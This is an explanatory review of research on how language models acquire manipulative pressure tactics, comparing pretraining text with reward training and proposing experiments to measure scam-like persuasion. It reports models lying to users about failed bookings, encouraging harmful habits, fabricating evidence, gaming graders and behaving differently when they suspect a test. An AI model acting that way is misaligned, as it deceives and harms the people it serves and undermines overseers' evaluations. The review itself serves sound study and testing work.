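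Before post-training, the model trained with 10 percent 4chan posts scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on a standard set of prompts, and the clean model scored 41.4, as expected if models learn toxicity from text. But after post-training on pairs of better and worse answers, the 4chan model was less toxic, scoring 27.5 to the clean model's 38.9. Li and colleagues think that training on more toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which makes it easier to suppress. A model trained on many scams might likewise be more manipulative at first and easier to correct later.

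In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI, then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving its developers. The scenarios came in two sets, and the extra documents about AI covered the situations in only one of them.

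| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and the benefit lasted through post-training. When the researchers told the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on the usual text. The model trained on extra accounts of misbehaviour also did somewhat better than the usual one, a reversal like the one with 4chan posts.

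These results show that pretraining text can affect tendencies as well as knowledge, at least in small models. They are weaker evidence of how models behave, because choosing between two described actions is much easier than pressing a reluctant customer over ten messages. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

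Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed existing models through their training to study sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints (copies saved during training) from 30 lines of models. In most lines the habit was present before post-training, which then strengthened or weakened it. In one model, an opposing opinion raised the chance that the model changed its verdict by 24 percentage points late in pretraining, and by 59 points soon after the developers added text containing instructions.

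Post-training largely determined which questions a model gave way on. Two models with the same pretraining but different post-training gave way on different questions. Giving way is almost the opposite of pressing someone, so the finding may not carry over to scam tactics. If it does, text could give a model its general readiness to use pressure, and post-training could determine when the model uses it.

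### Bad advice that spreads

Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Training on bad financial advice has the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including personal finance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. Wrong answers in every field led to broad misbehaviour, and subtly wrong answers led to slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers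 from zero to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56 to 46 percent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that a model trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers to 34.5 percent of questions outside finance, compared with a rate of about 27 percent for models fine-tuned on bad medical or sports advice.

Dishonesty can spread this way too. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), models fine-tuned on severely incorrect medical answers had a deception rate of 34.5 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for models fine-tuned on ordinary medical answers.

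The effect is fragile, however. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models on each of three kinds of bad advice, but made half the examples ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models still misbehaved broadly, at a rate of 18 percent, and it had been trained on risky financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the same content causes broader misbehavior when formatted as a request for advice, like the test questions, than when formatted as code to complete.

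These studies support the text explanation less strongly than they may appear to. In fine-tuning, the assistant gives the bad advice, so the model learns what kind of assistant it is, whereas a scam letter in pretraining comes from a scammer, often with a police warning attached. Risky advice also need not involve pressure, since an adviser can calmly recommend a terrible investment. The misbehaviour in these studies consists of behaviour such as recommending self-harm or expressing a wish to take over the world, not pressure tactics such as inventing a deadline.

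### The nearest tests of scam text

Two experiments fine-tuned models on persuasive text. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless examples of persuasion made it try to persuade people more often without being asked, including on harmful topics. The training used no reward, so imitation alone can make a model more likely to attempt persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how much a model's texts changed attitudes. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on claims paired with arguments increased that change by 0.30 standard deviations. Neither result shows that the models became manipulative, because a model can persuade with good reasons.

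*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. In it, researchers tuned GPT-J, an old open model, on scam-like conversations so that it would imitate scammers more convincingly, for use against messaging scams. Because the model was tuned to imitate scammers on request, the experiment doesn't show whether it would use their tactics unasked. No published study appears to have trained matched models with and without scam text and then checked whether they used pressure that nobody had requested.

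### Rewarding approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. They then trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

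In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. They rated the assistant poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying, but it began to discourage users from making the trip, which was harder to detect.

In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged the habit. Even when these users were only 2 percent of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the users' descriptions did not call them gullible. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity changed little.

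This is good evidence for the reward explanation. The pretraining text stayed the same, so it can't account for the change, and the model behaved harmfully where that was rewarded. But Williams and colleagues designed the users to give harmful behaviour good ratings. The experiment shows what such a reward can do to a model, but it didn't measure how often real users give one.

### Rewarding belief and sales

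Later work rewards persuasion itself. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small models act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger model played a juror and stated the probability that it would convict. The reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability over three rounds of argument:

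reward ≈ final belief − initial belief.

Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised a sceptical juror's belief in guilt from 10 percent by an average of 49 percentage points. After training, the average rise was 86 points. Invented evidence increased from about one piece per trial to more than six. Training also increased what the researchers call belief coercion, such as urging the jurors to update their belief. The habits carried over to tasks outside the training, including one where the model tried to persuade a buyer to view a house.

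Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief. Training rewarded them no differently from fabrication, so it could strengthen whichever the model found first. Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, because the trained models became worse at recognising when the evidence did not support their own claims.

The evidence on sales is more mixed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write pitches for electronic products and trained them on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. The table shows how often customers preferred the trained model's pitch, in percentage points above an even split, and how many pitches misrepresented the product.

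| Model and training | Gain in sales contests | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The largest relative increase in misrepresentation, 57 percent, came with almost no gain in sales, which fits poorly with the explanation that training strengthens misrepresentation because it works. That increase, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, also amounts to only about five more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products. El and Zou did find that real people preferred the trained Llama model's text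 in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training had some effect on humans, though not necessarily through the misleading claims.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about arousal. Wei and colleagues rewarded a change in stated belief, so a tactic that made someone act without changing their mind would have earned nothing. El and Zou rewarded a choice, but measured only false or misleading claims. The customers and jurors were also language models, which have no physical fear response and no bank to call. Frightening a simulated customer can earn a reward only if the model convincingly plays a frightened person. Threats and deadlines could therefore earn less reward with simulated audiences than with people, or more if the model playing the customer was trained on many stories about panicking victims.

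### When a model works out what the grader wants

A model trained on rewards might also learn, more generally, to do whatever it thinks will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned some copies of each checkpoint on invented documents saying that the grader, the automatic process that scores answers, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They fine-tuned other copies on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

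The early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so later in training the model's behaviour depended much more on what it had read about the grader.

These were coding tasks, and the results may not hold for conversations with customers. If they do, a model could use a false deadline even if no one had rewarded it for doing so. It would only need to have learned from its training text that deadlines increase sales, and to believe that its grader counts sales. In the o3 experiment, the belief about the grader came from documents, while the tendency to act on it grew during reward training.

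### An experiment that could decide

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the text and the reward in one study. Tice and colleagues provide a good template. Four models would share the same architecture and the same ordinary text, and would differ as follows:

| Model | Scam letters and scripts | Warnings about fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes |
| Scams only | Yes | No |
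| Warnings only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

All four models would get the same brief training in conversation, on examples without any selling. The researchers would then give each model a sales goal, without telling it how to sell, and count the pressure tactics it used. Next they would train copies of each model with rewards for sales and count the tactics again at several points during the training. Half the copies would sell to buyers who give in to pressure, and half to buyers who respond only to facts. If the use of pressure increased equally with both kinds of buyer, the increase could not be explained by pressure producing more sales.

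The possible results are easiest to see with invented numbers for the share of conversations that contain a pressure tactic, when the buyers give in to pressure:

| Explanation | With scam text, before and after reward | Without scam text, before and after reward |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 20%, then 20% | 2%, then 2% |
| Reward | 2%, then 40% | 2%, then 40% |
| Text supplies tactics, reward strengthens them | 5%, then 40% | 1%, then 8% |

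The last pattern looks most likely, because text changed the models' tendencies before post-training in the 4chan and AI-discourse experiments, and in the other experiments reward changed behaviour while the pretraining text stayed fixed. Measurements during training would also matter, since a model without scam text might reach the same 40 percent more slowly.

If reading about a tactic is enough to teach it, the "warnings only" model should use more pressure than the "neither" model. If the disapproval in the warnings matters more, that model should use less, much as accounts of well-behaved AI reduced bad choices in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

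If removing scams from the training text made no difference, models could still have learned the tactics from text, because countdown timers and guilt also appear in ordinary advertising and fiction. The researchers would need a fifth model trained without scams or high-pressure sales copy. Filtering out that sales copy would be hard, because the filter would have to distinguish false deadlines from real ones.

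Each of the models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Five would take 100,000 hours, or about $200,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, before any reward training. A pilot could be much cheaper. Li and colleagues trained each of their billion-parameter models in under 12 hours on 16 chips, so five versions repeated five times would take at most

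5 × 5 × 12 × 16 = 4,800 chip-hours.

The repeats would show how much models differ by chance, but models that small may not be capable enough to manipulate anyone. Researchers could also add scam text to a larger model's training data near the end of pretraining, when Tice and colleagues found that extra documents had a strong effect. That would test the effect of more scam text, but it could not show how a model trained without any would behave.

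### What filtering would cost

A model trained without examples of scams may not recognise one, which would be a serious loss for a bank that wants to screen messages, or for someone who asks a chatbot whether a caller is really from the police. In the 4chan experiment, models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as they were trained on more of it. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still use information given in the prompt, so a developer might make up some of the loss by including a description of current scams with each question. This would help only if the description covered the relevant scam, and scammers change their stories.

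Researchers could measure this drawback by testing whether each of the same four models notices a scam, and how early, in the 11,573 conversations in *PreScam* (2026), which were built from real reports to a scam-reporting platform. They would have to keep those conversations out of the training text. The collection would be too small to serve as training text anyway. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per conversation, it would make up about 0.002 percent of a 550-billion-token training set, whereas the documents that Tice and colleagues added made up about 1 percent.

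The comparison between the "full" and "warnings only" models would matter most to developers. If both recognised scams equally well, a developer could remove scammers' scripts from the training data and keep the police advice. But many warnings are useful because they quote the scam, so a filter that removed every quotation might leave a model that can say fraud is wrong but can't recognise it.

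## Building a test for arousal-based influence

Any experiment on where models pick up pressure tactics needs a reliable way to count them. It also needs to measure their effect, because a model might constantly use a tactic that influences no one. Researchers therefore separate a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after dealing with it. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier tests of persuasion measured changes in belief and overlooked whether a model would attempt harmful persuasion.

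The fullest test of both comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health.

### Three conditions and a choice of funds

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size. The first group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The second talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but had no instructions to manipulate and was told not to deceive people or invent facts. The third read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to a model.

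In the finance task, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a fund of large, established companies and a riskier fund of young technology firms. After at least five exchanges with the model, which argued for one of the funds, they divided the money again. They could then ask to speak to a financial adviser. They could also keep a real $1 bonus or stake it on the split they had chosen, with a chance of doubling or halving it.

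Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 35 percent switched after reading the cards, compared with 62 percent after talking to the model that had only a hidden goal and 65 percent after talking to the model told to manipulate. The conversations were much more persuasive than the cards, but these results don't show that manipulation was the reason. A model can answer questions, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the exchange may have helped people engage with the technical details.

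Staking the $1 bonus shows that participants were confident in their choice, whether or not the model had influenced it, so it is a limited measure of compliance. In the card group, 52 percent staked the bonus, compared with 60 and 62 percent in the two model groups. These figures cover everyone in the finance studies, including people who ended up preferring the fund the model had argued against.

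### Eight tactics and an automated judge

Akbulut and colleagues scored eight tactics:

- exaggerating or inventing a danger
- making the person feel guilty
- creating false urgency or scarcity
- making false promises
- pressing the person to conform
- maligning or unfairly blaming a group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person
- casting doubt on the person's own perception or memory

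With advice from outside experts, they chose these from a longer list in El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*.

A second language model marked which tactics appeared in each reply. The researchers first compared its labels with experts' labels on clear examples, where it was right 94.8 percent of the time. It found 93.8 percent of the cases where a tactic was present, and 92.8 percent of the replies it flagged contained the tactic.

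They then tried harder examples, taken from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On these, the judge agreed with human labels only 57.3 percent of the time. Experts also labelled a small number of them. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with lay people. Akbulut and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the judge was closer to the experts than lay people were, but 0.15 is very low. People evidently disagree about what counts as an appeal to fear.

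The judge is therefore better suited to comparing conditions than to measuring an exact rate. It probably rarely flags plain advice by mistake, because it found a tactic in only 1.9 percent of replies when Akbulut and colleagues had a model simply help simulated people make up their minds.

### More tactics, similar results

The judge scored real conversations only in the public policy studies. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent from the model with only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear, maligning a group and appeals to guilt were the most common. The 8.8 percent is the more worrying figure because nobody had asked for these tactics. If tactics were spread evenly and independently, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

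1 − 0.912⁵ ≈ 37%.

In practice they probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share lower.

The model told to manipulate used tactics more than three times as often, but it was hardly more successful:

| Public policy studies | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a tactic | n/a | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Existing view became stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
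| View reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of the differences between the two models was significant. For donations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 percentage points lower to 3 points higher, so a large effect is unlikely. In finance, the instruction to manipulate did significantly increase the share of people whose existing preferences strengthened, from 42 to 49 percent. In health, it raised both measures of belief. Without tactic counts for those studies, we can't tell whether the eight tactics caused these effects.

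Other experiments also found that manipulative tactics don't always predict how much people are influenced. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave each of 233 people either a neutral assistant, one with a hidden harmful goal, or one with the same goal and a set of psychological strategies. In financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 28.3 percent of cases with the neutral assistant, 61.4 percent with the hidden goal alone, and 59.6 percent with the goal and the strategies, so adding the strategies did not increase harmful choices. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8 percent for the neutral assistant and 62.3 percent for the hidden goal alone.) Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, ran automated detectors of manipulation on conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people. Whether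 a detector found any unethical strategy was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with how far people's beliefs moved.

Akbulut and colleagues also examined each tactic that appeared more than 100 times. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it cast doubt on the sources around them or maligned a group. No tactic was significantly associated with signing a petition or donating.

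Fear may still be effective despite this result, because the model may have used it mainly when someone was already disagreeing. In that case, people's resistance could have led the model to use fear, just as illness leads people to visit the doctor. Fear may also work less well for petitions than for scams, because signing a petition gives a frightened person little relief, unlike paying off a scammer.

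### What is missing for scams

None of the eight tactics covers affection. El-Sayed and colleagues list praise, flattery and statements about a relationship under "trust and rapport", separately from manipulative strategies. They rate the risk as intermediate because people are also more open to honest arguments from someone they trust. This is reasonable, but the warm model in the seven-day trial would probably have scored close to zero on the eight tactics, even though it got people to install its app.

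A judge that looks only for threats and deadlines could miss most of what an assistant does to influence people. When Sabour and colleagues gave their assistant a list of strategies, it used pleasant ones more often. In emotional decisions, 45.8 percent of its replies tried to make the person feel good, while 5.1 percent used guilt and 0.3 percent used urgency.

Impersonation scams begin with false authority and a false identity, which are on the longer list but not among the eight. Neither list includes telling the target to keep a secret, an instruction that kept both Charlotte Cowles and Ruchika Tandon from getting help.

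Akbulut and colleagues did not measure arousal, so their results can't show whether an appeal to fear frightened anyone. The conversations could be as short as five exchanges, whereas scammers may spend months building affection. The judge scored real conversations about policy but not those about money, and a false deadline would often sound odd in a conversation about policy.

### A test designed for scams

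Google DeepMind has released the materials others need to run studies with the same method, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). A test for scams could reuse much of that design.

Participants would earn a small bonus and then talk to a model about an offer that is slightly worse than keeping the money. An honest adviser would tell them to refuse. The researchers would compare three versions of the model:

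- **Helper:** its task is to help the person decide.
- **Seller:** its goal is to get the payment, and nobody tells it how.
- **Restrained seller:** it has the same goal, but its instructions forbid the listed tactics.

The helper and the seller do the same task, but only the seller has a reason to manipulate, so the difference in their use of tactics measures propensity. Comparing the payments that the seller and the restrained seller receive shows whether the tactics achieve more than ordinary persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues' studies of real people had no equivalent of the helper.

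Such a ban seems workable. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in several simulated settings. In a bargaining game, all six stopped lying when their instructions forbade manipulation. In simulated sales, the models' honesty depended more on how much manipulation would help them than on how the instructions described it. Researchers building the test should therefore vary how poor the offer is, since a model may not need pressure to sell a fair one.

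A single task would not be enough. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how manipulative they were in each of five settings, and the average correlation between the settings' rankings was only 0.055. With so few models, each correlation is very uncertain, but the result gives no reason to assume that a model honest in one setting will be honest in another. A test for scams could use one task built on worry about a loss, one on a promised gain, and one on a week of friendly conversation.

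To track the order of tactics, the judge would record each reply's position in the conversation and whether it used any of the eight tactics, affection, false authority or secrecy. The researchers could then see which tactics the model used before asking for money and which it used after a refusal. Affection needs particular care because a kind reply to a lonely person is not manipulation. DarkBench also has this problem of telling kindness from manipulation. The helper's replies would be the baseline, and only warmth beyond theirs would count against the seller.

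**Arousal, belief and action.** Participants would rate how agitated they felt, as in Kircanski and colleagues' rigged game, and how pleasant the feeling was. They would separately estimate the chance that the offer was genuine, and the researchers would record whether they paid. Asking participants whether the model manipulated them would be a poor substitute for these measures, since at least 79 percent of the people who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistants about money found the assistants helpful.

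These questions might calm people down or make them wary, so half the participants could answer them during the conversation and the other half only at the end. If the two halves paid at different rates, the researchers would know that the questions had interfered.

Participants could be asked to give up part of a bonus as a harmless stand-in for paying a scammer. El-Sayed and colleagues describe plans to test whether a model can persuade people to download a harmless fake virus, but giving up a bonus is closer to a scam because people lose something they have earned. The researchers would refund it afterwards. Participants should also have a working way to check the offer, such as a page with accurate information about it, so that the researchers can record who looks. Akbulut and colleagues, however, had a good practical reason to forbid participants to leave the browser window, since those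 who did might have discovered that the charities in the policy task were invented.

Some participants would have to wait an hour between the request and the decision, with no messages from the model. Half of them would have access to the page for checking the offer. If both halves paid less than people who decided at once, fading feelings would be a likely explanation. If only those with access to the page paid less, the benefit would probably come from checking. The researchers should separately report participants who don't return after the hour, because they may have lost interest in the study without recognizing that the offer was deceptive.

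### One conversation, scored

The table shows scores for an invented conversation with the seller. The person gives ratings at three points, with arousal rated from 1 (calm) to 9 (agitated).

| Model's reply | Tactic | Arousal | Chance the offer is genuine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Affection | 3 | 50% | |
| 2 | Affection | | | |
| 3 | None | | | |
| 4 | None; asks for payment | 3 | 60% | Refuses |
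| 5 | False urgency | | | |
| 6 | Guilt | | | |
| 7 | Secrecy | | | |
| 8 | None; asks again | 7 | 60% | Pays |

Akbulut and colleagues' eight tactics include only the urgency and the guilt, so a test based on them would count two of the eight replies, or 25 percent. Adding affection and secrecy to the list raises the count to five, or 63 percent. Neither total shows that the model was friendly until the person refused and then applied pressure in three of its next four replies. A model that began with pressure and later became friendly could have the same totals.

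The person became much more agitated between refusing and paying, but no more convinced, as Loewenstein's theory predicts. If their estimate had risen from 60 to 90 percent while arousal stayed at 3, deception would be the better explanation. If both had risen, the ratings alone could not show whether arousal or deception led to the payment.

Any one person might have paid for another reason, such as boredom, so the researchers would have to compare group averages. Even then, people who are easily agitated may also pay more readily. The delay helps with this problem because the researchers assign it at random, and it should lower arousal without changing what the model has said.

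### How many people it would take

The number of participants depends mostly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. The usual standards are 80 percent power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five, and a two-sided 5 percent level, meaning that it would report a difference one time in twenty when none existed. If the payment rates in two groups are *a* and *b*, and *m* is their average, each group needs

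*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*a* − *b*)².

Telling apart the two installation rates in the seven-day trial, 18 and 46 percent, takes about 43 people per group. Telling 15 percent from 20 percent takes about 900, because the required number rises roughly with the square of how much smaller the difference is, and this difference is five to six times smaller.

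Planning for the smaller difference is more realistic. In the policy studies, 12.1 percent of the card group donated, compared with 14.7 percent of people who talked to the model told to manipulate. A study would need about 2,700 people per group to detect a gap of that size reliably. Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,200, so the fact that they found no significant effect on donations is weak evidence that there was none.

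Testing the delay takes even more people. Suppose the restrained seller gets payments from 15 percent of people with or without a delay, while the seller using the tactics gets them from 20 percent without a delay and 15 percent with one. To show that the delay removed the effect of the tactics, the researchers would need about 1,700 people in each of the four groups, or 6,800 in all. That is fewer than Google DeepMind recruited, but it is only enough for one task in one country. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of Akbulut and colleagues' 24 comparisons, so results from one country would be a poor guide to another.

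### Simulated users

Using language models as the participants could cost much less, but they may not behave like people. When Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy conversations with simulated participants, the judge found tactics in 64.5 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate and 22.3 percent from the model with only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people.

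The persuading model may have put more pressure on the simulated participants because the researchers had told some of them to resist and challenge it. But the researchers could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would read its replies, so the two sets of figures may reflect different instructions as well as different participants.

Simulated people can also be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike than the real ones, and showed little realistic frustration. On an index of how closely simulators resembled people, the best scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. More capable models were not reliably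 better at simulating customers. If a simulated customer gives in at once, a model acting as the seller has no reason to use pressure, so the test could make the model look gentler than it is.

Simulated users are useful for trying out the scoring and finding tasks where a model is likely to apply pressure, but much less useful for measuring efficacy. When Shen and colleagues asked models to predict how far real people's beliefs had moved, the predictions correlated moderately with the actual shifts (about 0.3 to 0.5) but consistently underestimated them. Simulated arousal ratings also don't measure arousal, because the model only generates a number that suits the character.

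### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave well because it has detected that researchers are observing it. This is a practical concern because, in Højmark and colleagues' experiment with o3, the late version of the model changed its behaviour according to what it had read about its grader. If a model playing a seller recognises the set-up as a test of manipulation and expects testers to reward restraint, it may use less pressure than it would on a customer.

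Real participants help here because their messages look like those of real users. The researchers can also vary how artificial the task looks, and read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. If the model uses fewer tactics as the set-up becomes more artificial, the count from the most realistic version is the one to use. A model that suspects a test could also use more tactics, if it guesses that the exercise is a game in which any tactic is allowed. Comparing the results with a sample of the model's ordinary conversations would be the best check, though usually only the company that runs the model can do it.

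### What researchers can do to participants

Researchers testing manipulation have to conceal something from participants, because people who expect pressure will behave differently. Participants can agree beforehand to let the researchers withhold some information until the end. Akbulut and colleagues' debriefing included a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Sabour and colleagues used only hypothetical decisions and told participants afterwards which choices had been best.

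Sabour and colleagues also excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. They were right to do so, but the exclusion removes some of the people a scammer would find easiest to exploit, so the results may understate the danger. The ethical limit on frightening people may also lead a test to understate it, since we could learn little about the effects of terror from finding that mild worry does not raise payments. To stay within that limit, the researchers should check each reply before the participant sees it, block any that goes too far, and let people leave at any time with full pay.

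In a test of affection, someone who has confided in a friendly partner for a week may be hurt to learn that the partner was a model with something to sell, and a refund will not make up for that. The researchers could keep the friendship light, but that may make it less persuasive. King reports that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test higher-stakes manipulation ethically, including conversations about deeply held beliefs.

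### Significant harm and Article 5

These limits make it harder to use such a test to enforce the law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban applies if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

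The word "effect" matters for models that learn through rewards to pressure people. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on manipulative techniques can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. A company could therefore break the law with a sales assistant that had learned to frighten customers, even if its developers had rewarded it only for sales.

But an ethical experiment can't cause significant harm, so it can't directly show that the legal threshold has been crossed. Akbulut and colleagues accept this and count much smaller effects. They add that a small harm to each person may become a large one across a society. If a model's tactics raised the payment rate from 15 to 20 percent among a million people, at $2 each, they would lose an extra $100,000 in total, but no one would lose more than $2. It is doubtful whether a regulator would call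 that significant. The same five-point rise would be far more serious if the assistant were handling people's savings, but researchers could only infer that rise from the small-stakes result, and people may be more careful with larger sums.

The law is unlikely to prohibit the test. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include phishing simulations that teach people about security. A study that takes a few dollars from participants, returns them and explains what happened is similar, although the guidelines recommend judging each case separately.
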